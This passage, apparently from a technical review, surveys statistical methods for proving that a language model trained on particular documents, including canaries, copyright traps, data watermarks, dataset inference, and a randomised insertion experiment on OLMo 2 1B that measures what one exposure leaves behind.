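The proof needs no information about the training data, the training procedure or the distribution of losses. A model may happen to give some strings unusually low losses, but the claimant is unlikely to have drawn one of them.

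Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. There are a billion possible numbers, so if the site's number ranks in the top 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. The site has to choose the cut-off of 1,000 before looking at the ranking. It can save computation by ranking its number against a random sample of the alternatives, but ranking above all N sampled numbers gives a p-value of only 1/(N + 1), so reaching one in a million would take a sample of 999,999 numbers.

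The independence condition requires that the number not affect anything else in the training data. A number hidden in a page's code, where only web crawlers are likely to read it, should meet this condition. If another site copies the article and the number, a high rank still shows that the model trained on text containing the number, but that text may have come from the copy.

The lemma limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee detection, which depends on how well the model memorises a random string.

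### Canaries

Ranking random strings began as a way for developers to check their own models for leaks. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) insert random strings, called canaries, into training data and measure how highly the trained model ranks them:

canary exposure score = log₂ |X| − log₂ rank

A canary that ranks first among a billion candidates scores 29.9. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of rank/|X|, the fraction in the lemma, so a score of 20 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

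Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on 5 megabytes of financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The model gave that number the highest probability of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, about 15 times that of the runner-up, 281265117. Greedy decoding from "The random number is" would have missed it, because the most likely first digit was 0. Ranking candidates by probability can therefore provide very strong evidence of training even when simple extraction fails.

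The trace was far weaker in a much larger corpus. Carlini and colleagues put canaries made of random words into the training data of Smart Compose, Google's email sentence-completion tool. Canaries that occurred about once in a billion sequences left no measurable trace. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times scored about 10, which puts it in roughly the top 0.1% of candidates.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the score to test whether fine-tuning leaves traces of secret codes. The score depends on the number of candidates as well as the code's rank. A code that ranks first out of 1,000 scores about 10, and so does a code that ranks millionth out of a billion. The two results are equally strong evidence of training, but an attacker would find only the first code quickly.

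Ranking every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and colleagues often estimated the score by fitting a curve to the losses of a sample. This estimate is good enough for comparing training methods. An actual count would be safer in a legal dispute, because the lemma doesn't cover errors in the fitted curve.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch people who copied them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to books. They used Llama 2 7B to write nonsensical or unusual passages, inserted one passage repeatedly into each of 7,500 public-domain books, and included the books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. As non-members, they used passages generated in the same way but left out of the training data.

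The table shows the AUC for a score that divides the model's loss on a trap by Llama 2 7B's loss. Training made two passes over the books, so each trap appeared in training twice as many times as the column headings indicate.

| Trap length | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
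| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps repeated many times worked reasonably well. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the more unusual passages were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with about 0.65 for the most predictable. Two existing methods for detecting traces of whole books had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524 on books without traps.

Inserting a 100-token trap 1,000 times adds about 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of the books in the study, which is too much to add to a published novel. A website, however, could hide the traps from readers, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler picks up text from an invisible page element.

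Zhang and colleagues note that the study does not use a ranking test or bound the false-positive rate. A publisher could add a ranking test by generating many traps with the same settings, publishing one at random, and later ranking it against the others.

Developers who remove repeated passages from their data might also remove the traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes fuzzy traps, whose copies differ slightly from each other. It acknowledges that a developer who knows about the traps might still be able to remove them.

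### Data watermarks

A data watermark spreads the random choice across a whole collection. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) describe a test with four steps:

1. Draw a secret random seed.
2. Use the seed to alter every document in the collection, then publish only the altered versions.
3. Measure the model's loss on the published watermark and on watermarks made from many other seeds.
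4. Use the share of other seeds with a lower loss as the p-value.

One watermark appends the same random characters to every document. Another replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, a substitution that readers can't see but that changes how the model splits words into tokens. Many publishers can append characters without interfering with each other. When several publishers use lookalike letters, however, the model is trained on many variants of the same words, and each publisher's variant stands out less.

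In small models trained for the study, adding the watermark to more than about 200 documents made it little easier to detect. Longer watermarks were easier to detect because the average loss on a long random string varies less. Detection also became harder as the training set grew and easier as the model grew.

Wei and colleagues also tested a much larger open model, BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, using strings already in its training data. The strings were hashes from posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. A program computes a hash from a file, and the result looks almost random. BLOOM's losses reliably distinguished hashes that occurred at least 90 times from newly generated random strings, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. The loss on one 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times was ten standard deviations from the average for random strings, while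 32-character hashes needed more than 100 occurrences to give a strong result. The threshold of 90 is rough because some hashes occurred many times in the same post, and a 5% false-positive rate would be too high for most accusations.

These tests require token probabilities, which most commercial assistants don't provide. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) instead adds invented facts to the documents and later asks the assistant about those facts. These watermarks remained detectable after post-training and were harder for data filters to remove. A newspaper using this method would have to be careful about where it published the false information.

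Zhang and colleagues also endorse watermarks in word choice. A language model can secretly divide its vocabulary at random into a green and a red list and slightly favour the green words when it generates text. A second model trained on this text learns some of this preference, and a test can detect it even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. This works best for owners of machine-generated text, such as a company that suspects a competitor of training on its model's answers.

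### The order of a benchmark

Sometimes a benchmark's questions are already in random order. The published order is then no more likely than any other to receive the highest log-likelihood from a model that has not trained on the file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a test on this. It computes the log-likelihood of the whole file in its published order and after repeated shuffles of the questions, then counts how often a shuffled version scores higher.

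With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/101. To get lower values with less computation, Oren and colleagues split the file into blocks of consecutive questions. For each block, they subtract the average log-likelihood of its shuffled versions from that of the original order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. The false-positive guarantee for this version is approximate, and becomes more accurate with more data.

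They tested the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten benchmarks. The test did not detect any of the three benchmarks that appeared only once, whose p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.48. For the three benchmarks that appeared ten times, each with 1,000 questions, the p-values were below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

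Oren and colleagues then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions. With nearly 40 tests, a standard correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below about 0.0013, so this result is borderline.

The test depends on the order being random. If a file numbers its questions or groups similar ones together, a model may assign a higher probability to the published order even if it has never trained on the file. Oren and colleagues used a model trained only on biomedical text as a check, and suspected that at least 14 of the sets in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, were not in random order. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Gemma, Google's open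 model. Some of the reported contamination could be a false positive if some of those benchmark files are not in random order.

A benchmark's creators can avoid the problem by shuffling the questions before release and saying so. The test still only detects training on the file in its published order. It would probably miss training on the same questions in a different order, or on the websites they came from.

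### Dataset inference

Most authors and publishers did not plant anything in their work before it was scraped, and the evidence from one document is often very weak. Even with an otherwise identical model for comparison, Banaei and colleagues detected only a few percent of members at a 1% false-positive rate. But those who own a large collection may be able to combine many weak results into a strong one.

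Dataset inference, as Maini and colleagues describe it, compares a suspect collection with similar texts that the owner has kept private. An author might compare the published chapters of a book with unpublished drafts. The test has three steps:

1. Split both collections into two parts, and calculate 52 membership scores for every text in the first parts.
2. Fit a linear model that uses these scores to separate the suspect texts from the private ones.
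3. Apply this model to the second parts, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members.

The linear model is useful because different scores work on different kinds of text. Maini and colleagues tested Pythia 12B on the 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 texts from each. The p-value was below 0.1 for every part, and often below 10⁻³⁰. When both collections came from unseen data, it was always above 0.1. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. But a threshold of 0.1 is lenient, since it allows a false accusation in one case in ten.

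The fitted model will use any difference between the two collections, even one unrelated to training. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article is usually more complete and better written than its drafts. An author could remove this difference by preparing two equally finished versions and tossing a coin to decide which to publish, but that again requires planning ahead. Even then, other people may quote or discuss the published version, so publication effects remain a problem.

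*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that uses only a model's text output, without token probabilities. The method may fail if the developer trained on less than half of the suspect collection.

### From a collection to a list of documents

A copyright claimant may need to name the works that a developer used. Even a low false-positive rate produces many false accusations across a large collection, so the auditor needs to limit the false-discovery rate. This is the expected share of works on the final list that the developer did not use.

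The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate. Suppose an auditor tests ten documents and accepts a false-discovery rate of 10%. The procedure sorts the p-values and compares the lowest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.10. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then flags the corresponding document and all those before it. If the lowest four p-values are 0.004, 0.023, 0.028 and 0.200, and the rest are higher, it flags three documents. It flags the second, even though that p-value is above its own limit of 0.02, because the third is within its limit of 0.03.

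Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, apply this procedure to p-values from the conformal test described earlier. They also estimate what share of the candidates are members, which lets the test flag more documents. On WikiMIA, 4.94% of the flagged texts were non-members, against a target of 5%. In that experiment, both the controls and the unused candidates came from 2023 or later. If the unused candidates in a real audit are as old as the members, as they may be, controls from after the cutoff would not limit how many of them are wrongly flagged.

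The framework that Niu and colleagues published in November 2026 covers single documents, whole collections and lists of suspicious documents. It starts by scoring each document:

1. Divide the document into chunks and calculate several membership scores for each chunk. Combine them with a logistic regression fitted on documents whose membership is known.
2. Give each chunk a p-value by ranking it against chunks from known non-members.
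3. Convert each p-value p to cot(πp) and average the results. A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing and one of 0.001 contributes about 318, so a few strongly memorised passages can determine the score of a long document.
4. Rank the document's score against the scores of other known non-members, which gives a p-value for the whole document.

The framework tests a collection by comparing its documents' scores with those of the non-members. It measures the difference between the two score distributions, then shuffles the documents between the groups many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large. It produces a list of documents by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values.

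The table shows results for collections in which half the documents were members. The collection test used a significance level of 5%, and the lists had a target false-discovery rate of 10%.

| Documents | Use in training | AUC for single documents | Collections detected | Members correctly listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 0.755 | About 75% with 30 papers, 100% with 100 | Under 10% |
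| Synthetic web text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 0.848 | 96.7% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.970 | 100% | About 75% |

An auditor could be nearly certain that a collection of 100 scientific papers contained training data without being able to identify most of the papers used in training. The AUC of 0.755 is surprisingly high, given that perplexity alone reached only 0.534 on the same papers. A classifier that doesn't use the model's outputs would help check whether the regression learned something other than membership.

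The framework needs a lot of data. The regression requires examples of both members and non-members, and steps 2 and 4 each require further non-members. Identifying a single document out of 100 as a member at a 10% false-discovery rate requires a p-value of 0.001 or lower, and therefore at least 999 non-members in step 4. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might help provide the membership labels, but a developer facing a lawsuit has little reason to do so. As an alternative, they mention using old public texts as presumed members and new texts as non-members, but the regression may then separate texts by age rather than by membership.

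### What good matching can and cannot answer

Niu and colleagues' guarantees, like those of any conformal test, assume that unused documents and control documents are exchangeable. If they are, differences between old and new text are no longer a problem. Niu and colleagues also prove that if exchangeability holds only approximately, the error rate rises by at most δ, where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the actual and ideal joint distributions of scores give to the same event. With δ = 0.01, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate stays within 6%, but one designed for 0.1% could reach 1.1%.

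An auditor can't measure δ directly without knowing which documents are members. Because δ covers all the scores together, small differences per document can add up over a large collection. Testing more documents therefore makes the audit more sensitive to poor matching as well as to training. In one of Niu and colleagues' experiments, using too many long medical answers as controls pushed the false-discovery rate above its 10% target when only a tenth of the candidates were members.

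Matching also partly answers the objection that the model may happen to behave oddly on a particular text. If the candidate and the controls are exchangeable, the candidate is no more likely than any control to be the odd text, so the average error rate already includes such cases. That error rate doesn't apply to a text the claimant selected for its high score. An author who tests twenty books and takes only the most suspicious one to court needs to correct for having tested all twenty.

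The effects of publication are harder to match, because a control published after the cutoff has no reviews or fan sites in the training data. An auditor can reduce the problem by focusing on long passages that reviews and fan sites rarely reproduce, but would still have to argue that little of the remaining gap comes from those sources.

Texts that closely resemble training texts cause a similar problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag non-members that are similar to a member. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often it wrongly flags these non-members. Controls that match the candidate in date and topic don't solve this if the candidate closely resembles a text in the training data and the controls do not.

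The canary experiment shows the same effect on a small scale. The number 281265117 was not in the training data, but it ranked second out of a billion because it differs from the inserted number by one digit. This kind of error is very unlikely for a number drawn at random, since only 81 of the billion numbers are one digit away from any given number. The same reasoning does not apply to news articles, because other sites often copy and rewrite them.

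Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of evidence that requires no preparation, word-for-word extraction, and treat it as another ranking test. If a tester tries |P| prompts and there are |U| plausible continuations, all equally likely beforehand, the chance that a model not trained on the passage produces the right one is at most about |P|/|U|. The sequence "1 2 3 4" has only one obvious continuation, so a match proves nothing. A long passage of original prose has an enormous number of alternatives, so a chance match is very unlikely unless the tester tries a huge number of prompts.

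They describe equal likelihood as a simplifying assumption and do not define exactly which continuations count as plausible. Their case for extraction therefore depends on the ratio being so small that these details don't matter. The comparison between *The Da Vinci Code* and Dan Brown's later novel is persuasive for much the same reason. A membership score only slightly above those of its matched controls could easily be due to differences that the matching did not remove.

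## A randomised experiment on OLMo 2: what one exposure leaves behind

Drawing a string at random before publication answers most of the objections to membership tests. Researchers who train the model themselves can randomise ordinary documents in the same way. In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm did this using a real developer's training recipe. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with one document inserted from each of 7,814 matched pairs, then compared the result with a run that the Allen Institute for AI had already released.

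### The same training run with and without the documents

The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then put it through mid-training, a shorter stage on higher-quality data. Nearly half of the 50-billion-token mix described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) is filtered web text. Most of the rest is mathematics and instruction data, with smaller amounts of Wikipedia, academic papers and StackExchange posts. During this stage the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, falls steadily to zero.

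The institute published the training data and the random seed that determines its order, so the KTH team could rebuild the exact sequence of 12.2 million chunks of 4,096 tokens each. They trained a second model on the same sequence, but replaced the chunks at 24,081 positions (0.2%) with their own documents. The released model, trained on the original sequence, is the counterfactual.

The experiment had five steps:

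1. Collect documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, and search the training data to remove those the model has already seen.
2. Within each source, group the documents by length, sort each group by how well the model predicts them before mid-training, and pair neighbours.
3. Flip a coin for each pair to decide which document goes into training and which stays out.
4. After training, calculate each document's gain, which is its mean log-likelihood per token under the new model minus that under the released run.
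5. Subtract the held-out document's gain from the inserted document's gain.

The gain is the reference ratio, with the released run as the reference model. In an invented example, an inserted paper scores −2.40 under the new model and −2.46 under the released run, a gain of 0.06. Its held-out partner scores −2.45 and −2.49, a gain of 0.04, so the difference for this pair is 0.02.

Subtracting the released run's score removes most of the effect of how predictable each text is, and subtracting the partner's gain removes whatever the experiment did to papers of that kind in general. The two papers still differ in other ways, but the coin was equally likely to pick either, so those differences cancel on average. If other websites discuss one of the papers, both models trained on the same discussions, so the design also avoids the problem of publication effects.

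### A clear effect that rarely identifies a document

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with each inserted document used once. On average, insertion raised a document's log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229). The inserted document had the higher gain in 85.4% of pairs. If insertion had no effect, the difference within each pair would be as likely to be negative as positive, but none of 100,000 random reassignments of the signs produced an average as large as the observed one.

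But the differences vary widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect. When Banaei and colleagues used the gain to classify individual documents, the AUC was 0.767. A threshold that flagged 1% of the held-out documents caught 186 of the 4,832 members, or 3.8%. One that flagged 0.1% of the held-out documents caught 0.19% of members. Training raised the scores of nearly all the inserted documents slightly, but few ended up clearly above the held-out ones.

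The AUC is lower than 85.4% partly because it compares documents of different kinds. Within a pair, a forum post is compared with a similar forum post, but the AUC also compares it with physics papers, whose gains were higher whether or not the model trained on them.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, September 2026), an observational study, found a much fainter trace. It counted how often 747 sentences from six classic novels occur in the pretraining data of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, and checked whether the model that had seen a sentence more often also predicted it better. Among sentences from the same novel, the rank correlation between extra copies and loss was −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter models, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. For the larger pair it was −0.07, which could be due to chance.

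The two results are compatible. OLMo 2 and Pythia have different training data and split text into tokens differently, so much of the difference between their scores is unrelated to how often they saw a sentence. A sentence of 10 to 16 words also gives few tokens to average over. The KTH comparison removes nearly all of the differences between models, so it can measure such a small effect precisely.

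### What a flag is worth

Whether a flagged document is likely to be a member depends on how common members are among the candidates. If p is the share of members, Bayes' rule gives

precision = (p × true-positive rate) / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed reporting it because most earlier evaluations used equal numbers of members and non-members, which is rarely realistic.

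Suppose 0.2% of 100,000 candidates are members, roughly the share of training chunks that the KTH team replaced. The test would flag about 8 of the 200 members and about 998 of the 99,800 non-members, so only about 0.8% of its flags would be correct.

If 5% of the candidates are members, precision rises to 17%, and if half are, it is 79%. The flag always multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. When only 0.2% of candidates are members, the prior odds are 1 to 499, so almost all flagged candidates are still non-members. Even a test that caught every member at a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 17% at those odds.

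Other reference-based attacks have the same problem. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision on models that generalise well fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels when members were rare and the attacker had to set thresholds without labelled data from the target model. LiRA's scores still ranked members above non-members well enough to be useful.

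Banaei and colleagues also tried to produce a list of members with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. Using the reference ratio, the procedure selected no documents, even when half the candidates were members. Each candidate's p-value came from a comparison with 3,865 non-members, so the lowest possible value was 1/3,866. In a half-member pool, the procedure could select a document only if at least ten candidates scored above all of those non-members, which rarely happens when members' and non-members' scores overlap so much.

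### Why thirteen pairs are enough for a collection

An auditor who wants to know only whether a collection was in the training data can average over its documents. The review *SoK* (2024) treats documents and datasets as separate units for membership inference, and the KTH results quantify how much the two problems differ.

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect that really exists. To see how many pairs a test needs for 80% power, start with the average difference over n pairs. Its standard error is 0.0309/√n. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects "no effect" when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that line. This gives

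0.0221 = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.0309 / √n

n = (2.487 × 0.0309 / 0.0221)² ≈ 12.1

Rounding up gives 13 pairs. The standard error is then about 0.0086, so the average has to exceed 0.0141 to be significant, and the expected average is 0.0221. The formula assumes that the average is normally distributed. The researchers checked the formula by repeatedly drawing 13 of their real pairs at random, and 81% of these draws gave a significant result.

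At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, the same formula gives about 20 pairs, which is still a small collection.

The researchers also compared groups of members with groups of non-members without using the pairing. With one document in each group, the AUC is 0.767, as before. It rises to 0.949 with ten documents and 0.990 with 20. Averaging over more documents raises the AUC because much of the variation between documents is unrelated to membership and cancels out, while the effect of training doesn't.

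### How close the reference model has to be

The KTH team repeated the analysis with two reference models that an outside auditor could more plausibly obtain than the exact counterfactual. One is another Allen Institute run of the same stage, with the same data in a different order. The other is the public checkpoint from just before mid-training.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs for 80% power |
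| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same data, different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

Changing the order of the data made little difference. On documents that neither run used, the average difference between the two official runs was almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token. This variation accounts for about 12% of the variance between pairs.

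The earlier checkpoint is a much worse reference because it predates all of mid-training. The difference between it and the new model includes everything the model learned from 50 billion tokens, and that varies from document to document. The required number of pairs grows with the square of the ratio of the spread to the effect, so it rises quickly as the reference gets noisier.

These results are encouraging for auditors of open models, but a retrained reference would usually be harder to get than the table makes it look. The alternative run used exactly the same data mixture, and an auditor who had to reconstruct the mixture from a published description would probably get worse results.

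### What the standard scores recovered

The usual likelihood scores, which need no reference model, did little better than guessing on these pairs. The table uses the same 4,832 members and their held-out partners.

| Score | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zlib ratio | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.559 | 1.5% |
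| Surprise over all tokens | 0.566 | 1.6% |

The last score subtracts the model's expected log-probability at each position from the log-probability of the true token, and averages the result over the whole document. Despite its name, it isn't Zhang and Wu's surprise score, which uses only selected tokens.

Members and non-members in this experiment were about equally difficult to predict before training, and most of the scores could barely distinguish them afterwards. This supports the explanation that the scores' earlier successes came largely from differences between the texts. Training did still leave a trace, which the comparison with the released run revealed for the same documents.

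Min-K%++ may beat Min-K% because it calibrates the score at every position, and selecting the hardest tokens may add nothing. The all-token surprise score calibrates each position in much the same way without selecting the hardest tokens, and it does slightly better than Min-K%++.

This result is only suggestive. The confidence intervals of the two best scores overlap, and the scores also differ in that Min-K%++ divides by a standard deviation. Most of the advantage comes from arXiv papers. With the released run as reference, the ordering reverses. Combining the reference ratio with Min-K% raises the AUC to 0.816, while combining it with Min-K%++ lowers it to 0.665.

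*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark built on the same family of models, also found the opposite. It matched members and non-members on quality, date and vocabulary where possible, but not on difficulty. Averaged over four sizes of OLMo 2 and three training stages, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.66 and Min-K%++ only 0.56. The simple zlib ratio did best, at 0.68. A classifier given only the words in the texts scored about 0.50, so obvious differences in vocabulary don't explain these results.

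Much of the success in *OLMo-Detect* came from mathematics problems, especially GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This may be because the model was trained on these problems in several forms. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the mid-training data included GSM8K's training questions, versions with the numbers changed, and other rewritten versions. One of these problems may therefore have influenced the model much more than a KTH document that appeared once.

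### Better thresholds, and why forum posts were easier

The reference ratio gives a short document the same score as a long one if their average gains are equal, although the average for the long document is usually more reliable. The KTH team corrected for this by dividing each document's ratio by its estimated standard error:

standardised ratio = mean difference per token / (standard deviation of the differences / √effective number of tokens)

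The effective number of tokens is usually lower than the actual number because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar differences. Suppose two documents each have a mean difference of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardised ratio is 1.2 for a document with 400 effective tokens and 6 for one with 10,000.

Standardisation barely changed the AUC, which rose to 0.778, but it more than doubled the share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate, from 3.8% to 8.8%. It also reduced the number of pairs needed for a collection test from 13 to 7. The gain for lists of individual documents was small. When half the candidates were members, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flagged about 54 of the 4,832, along with three non-members. When 5% were members, it flagged almost none.

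ArXiv non-members had the highest gains, so they determined the single threshold used for all documents, and the test flagged a forum post only if it scored higher than almost every unseen paper. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised the overall detection rate to 16.5% for the reference ratio and 31.4% for the standardised ratio. To do this, an auditor would need to know what kind of document they are testing and have suitable non-members of that kind.

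The table shows the results for the reference ratio with separate thresholds.

| Documents | Average effect (nats per token) | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange posts | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Older Wikipedia pages missing from the training data | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| New Wikipedia pages | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| ArXiv papers | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
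| Opening sections of arXiv papers | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

Training affected the forum posts and the papers by about the same amount, but the posts were much easier to identify because gains varied much less among unseen posts than among unseen papers. If gains followed a normal distribution, the AUCs would imply a standard deviation of about 0.010 for posts and 0.028 for papers. An effect of 0.025 is about 2.5 standard deviations for posts but only 0.9 for papers.

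For papers with at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 using the first 16 tokens to 0.726 using the first 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. By then the average for each paper was already precise, and the remaining problem was that some unseen papers gained much more than others.

The experiment itself may have made papers harder to identify. Papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens, and training on so many of them could have raised the scores of some unseen papers more than others. A run that inserted mostly forum posts might narrow the gap.

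The 52% figure also comes from a favourable situation. The overall rate with separate thresholds fell from 16.5% to 8.2% with the reference that used the same data in a different order, and to 2.8% with the earlier checkpoint. The rates for individual kinds of document are imprecise because each kind had few non-members near its threshold, only about ten for StackExchange.

### Documents that gained without being inserted

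Documents that the researchers never inserted also became more probable. The held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, more than the 0.0232 that insertion added for arXiv papers. Unseen Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066. A separate set of arXiv papers outside the matched pairs gained 0.0440, so the effect is not limited to the held-out partners.

This is probably because training on thousands of papers made the model better at predicting papers in general. The new run also used different hardware and some different software, which could have contributed. But arXiv had by far the most inserted text and the largest shift, which points to the data as the cause. Among the smaller sources, the shifts didn't follow the amount of inserted text, so the experiment doesn't establish how spillover grows with the amount of training.

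An inserted arXiv paper therefore gained about 0.065 nats per token in total, but only about a third of that came from its own insertion. An auditor who compared the two models without looking at unseen papers would wrongly attribute the whole gain to membership. Testing more papers wouldn't correct this error, because averaging doesn't remove an improvement that affects every paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, a collection test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

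The dataset inference test of Maini and colleagues has the same weakness. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested it and two other collection-level methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. On Pythia, with well-matched control sets, dataset inference was correct in 28 of 32 cases and gave no false positives. When the suspect and control sets differed, as a benchmark's training and test splits may, the difference sometimes led to a false positive.

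The KTH experiment accidentally showed how easily this happens. For 278 pairs, the researchers inserted one paper's text from its LaTeX source but took its partner's text from a PDF. The released run's scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, although it had trained on neither. When the researchers scored both groups in the same format, the AUC fell to 0.48 or below, as it should. Training on a paper's LaTeX version still affected its PDF version, but only about 35% as much as the LaTeX version itself.

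### More copies, stronger evidence

The researchers inserted some arXiv papers several times. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Effect divided by standard deviation | Members caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% |
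| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% |

The effect reached 0.3281 with 16 copies and 0.7258 with 32, and showed no sign of levelling off. One copy raised the geometric mean of the token probabilities by about 2%, and 32 copies roughly doubled it.

Detection improves more slowly than the effect because repetition affects some papers much more than others. From one copy to eight, the average effect grew almost sevenfold while the standard deviation roughly doubled. With eight copies, only about 13% of flags would be correct if 0.2% of candidates were members, compared with 81% if 5% were members.

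The experiment had only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one, except for 32 copies, which had 40. Each threshold therefore depends on one or two held-out papers, and the detection rates are rough. In another 60 pairs, the researchers put all four copies within 1% of the run. The average effect was 0.0757, close to the 0.0802 for copies spread throughout the run.

They also re-inserted 299 Wikipedia pages that had already appeared in both earlier training and mid-training. On average, the extra exposure changed the likelihood slightly less than a first exposure to a new page did, but it was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.957 compared with 0.874 for new pages.

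### Forgetting hidden by the learning rate

Banaei and colleagues scored the inserted documents at 24 checkpoints and found that the model forgot most of what it learned from those inserted early in mid-training, even though these had about the same effect on the final model as documents inserted late.

Each document's likelihood jumped soon after the model trained on it, then declined as training continued. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, and 21% of it survived to the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at only 0.0217, but 82% survived. The final effects come out almost identical:

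0.0843 × 0.21 ≈ 0.0177

0.0217 × 0.82 ≈ 0.0178

The high learning rate at the start of training produced a large effect, but later training had plenty of time to erase it. The low rate near the end produced a small effect that had little time to fade. Under a different learning-rate schedule, the effect's initial size and its fading probably wouldn't balance so closely.

Across all documents, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Each update uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the longest interval covers roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens. The real losses are larger, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came on average 495 updates after it, when the effect had already begun to fade.

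Bordt and Pawelczyk saw the same spike and decline when they retrained OLMo 2 1B. Hayes and colleagues found that texts used later in training tended to be easier to identify, although text length also mattered. The KTH results suggest that the learning-rate schedule can weaken or remove this effect, so a document's position in the training order isn't enough to predict how easy it will be to identify.

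### What survived post-training

The researchers then post-trained both models with the Allen Institute's recipe, using identical data and settings. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and then two stages of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

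| After | Average effect (nats per token) | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.0199 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

The final model kept 89% of the average effect. The AUC's margin over chance fell by about a quarter, mostly because the effects varied more. The AUC dropped from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts but rose from 0.718 to 0.737 for arXiv papers.

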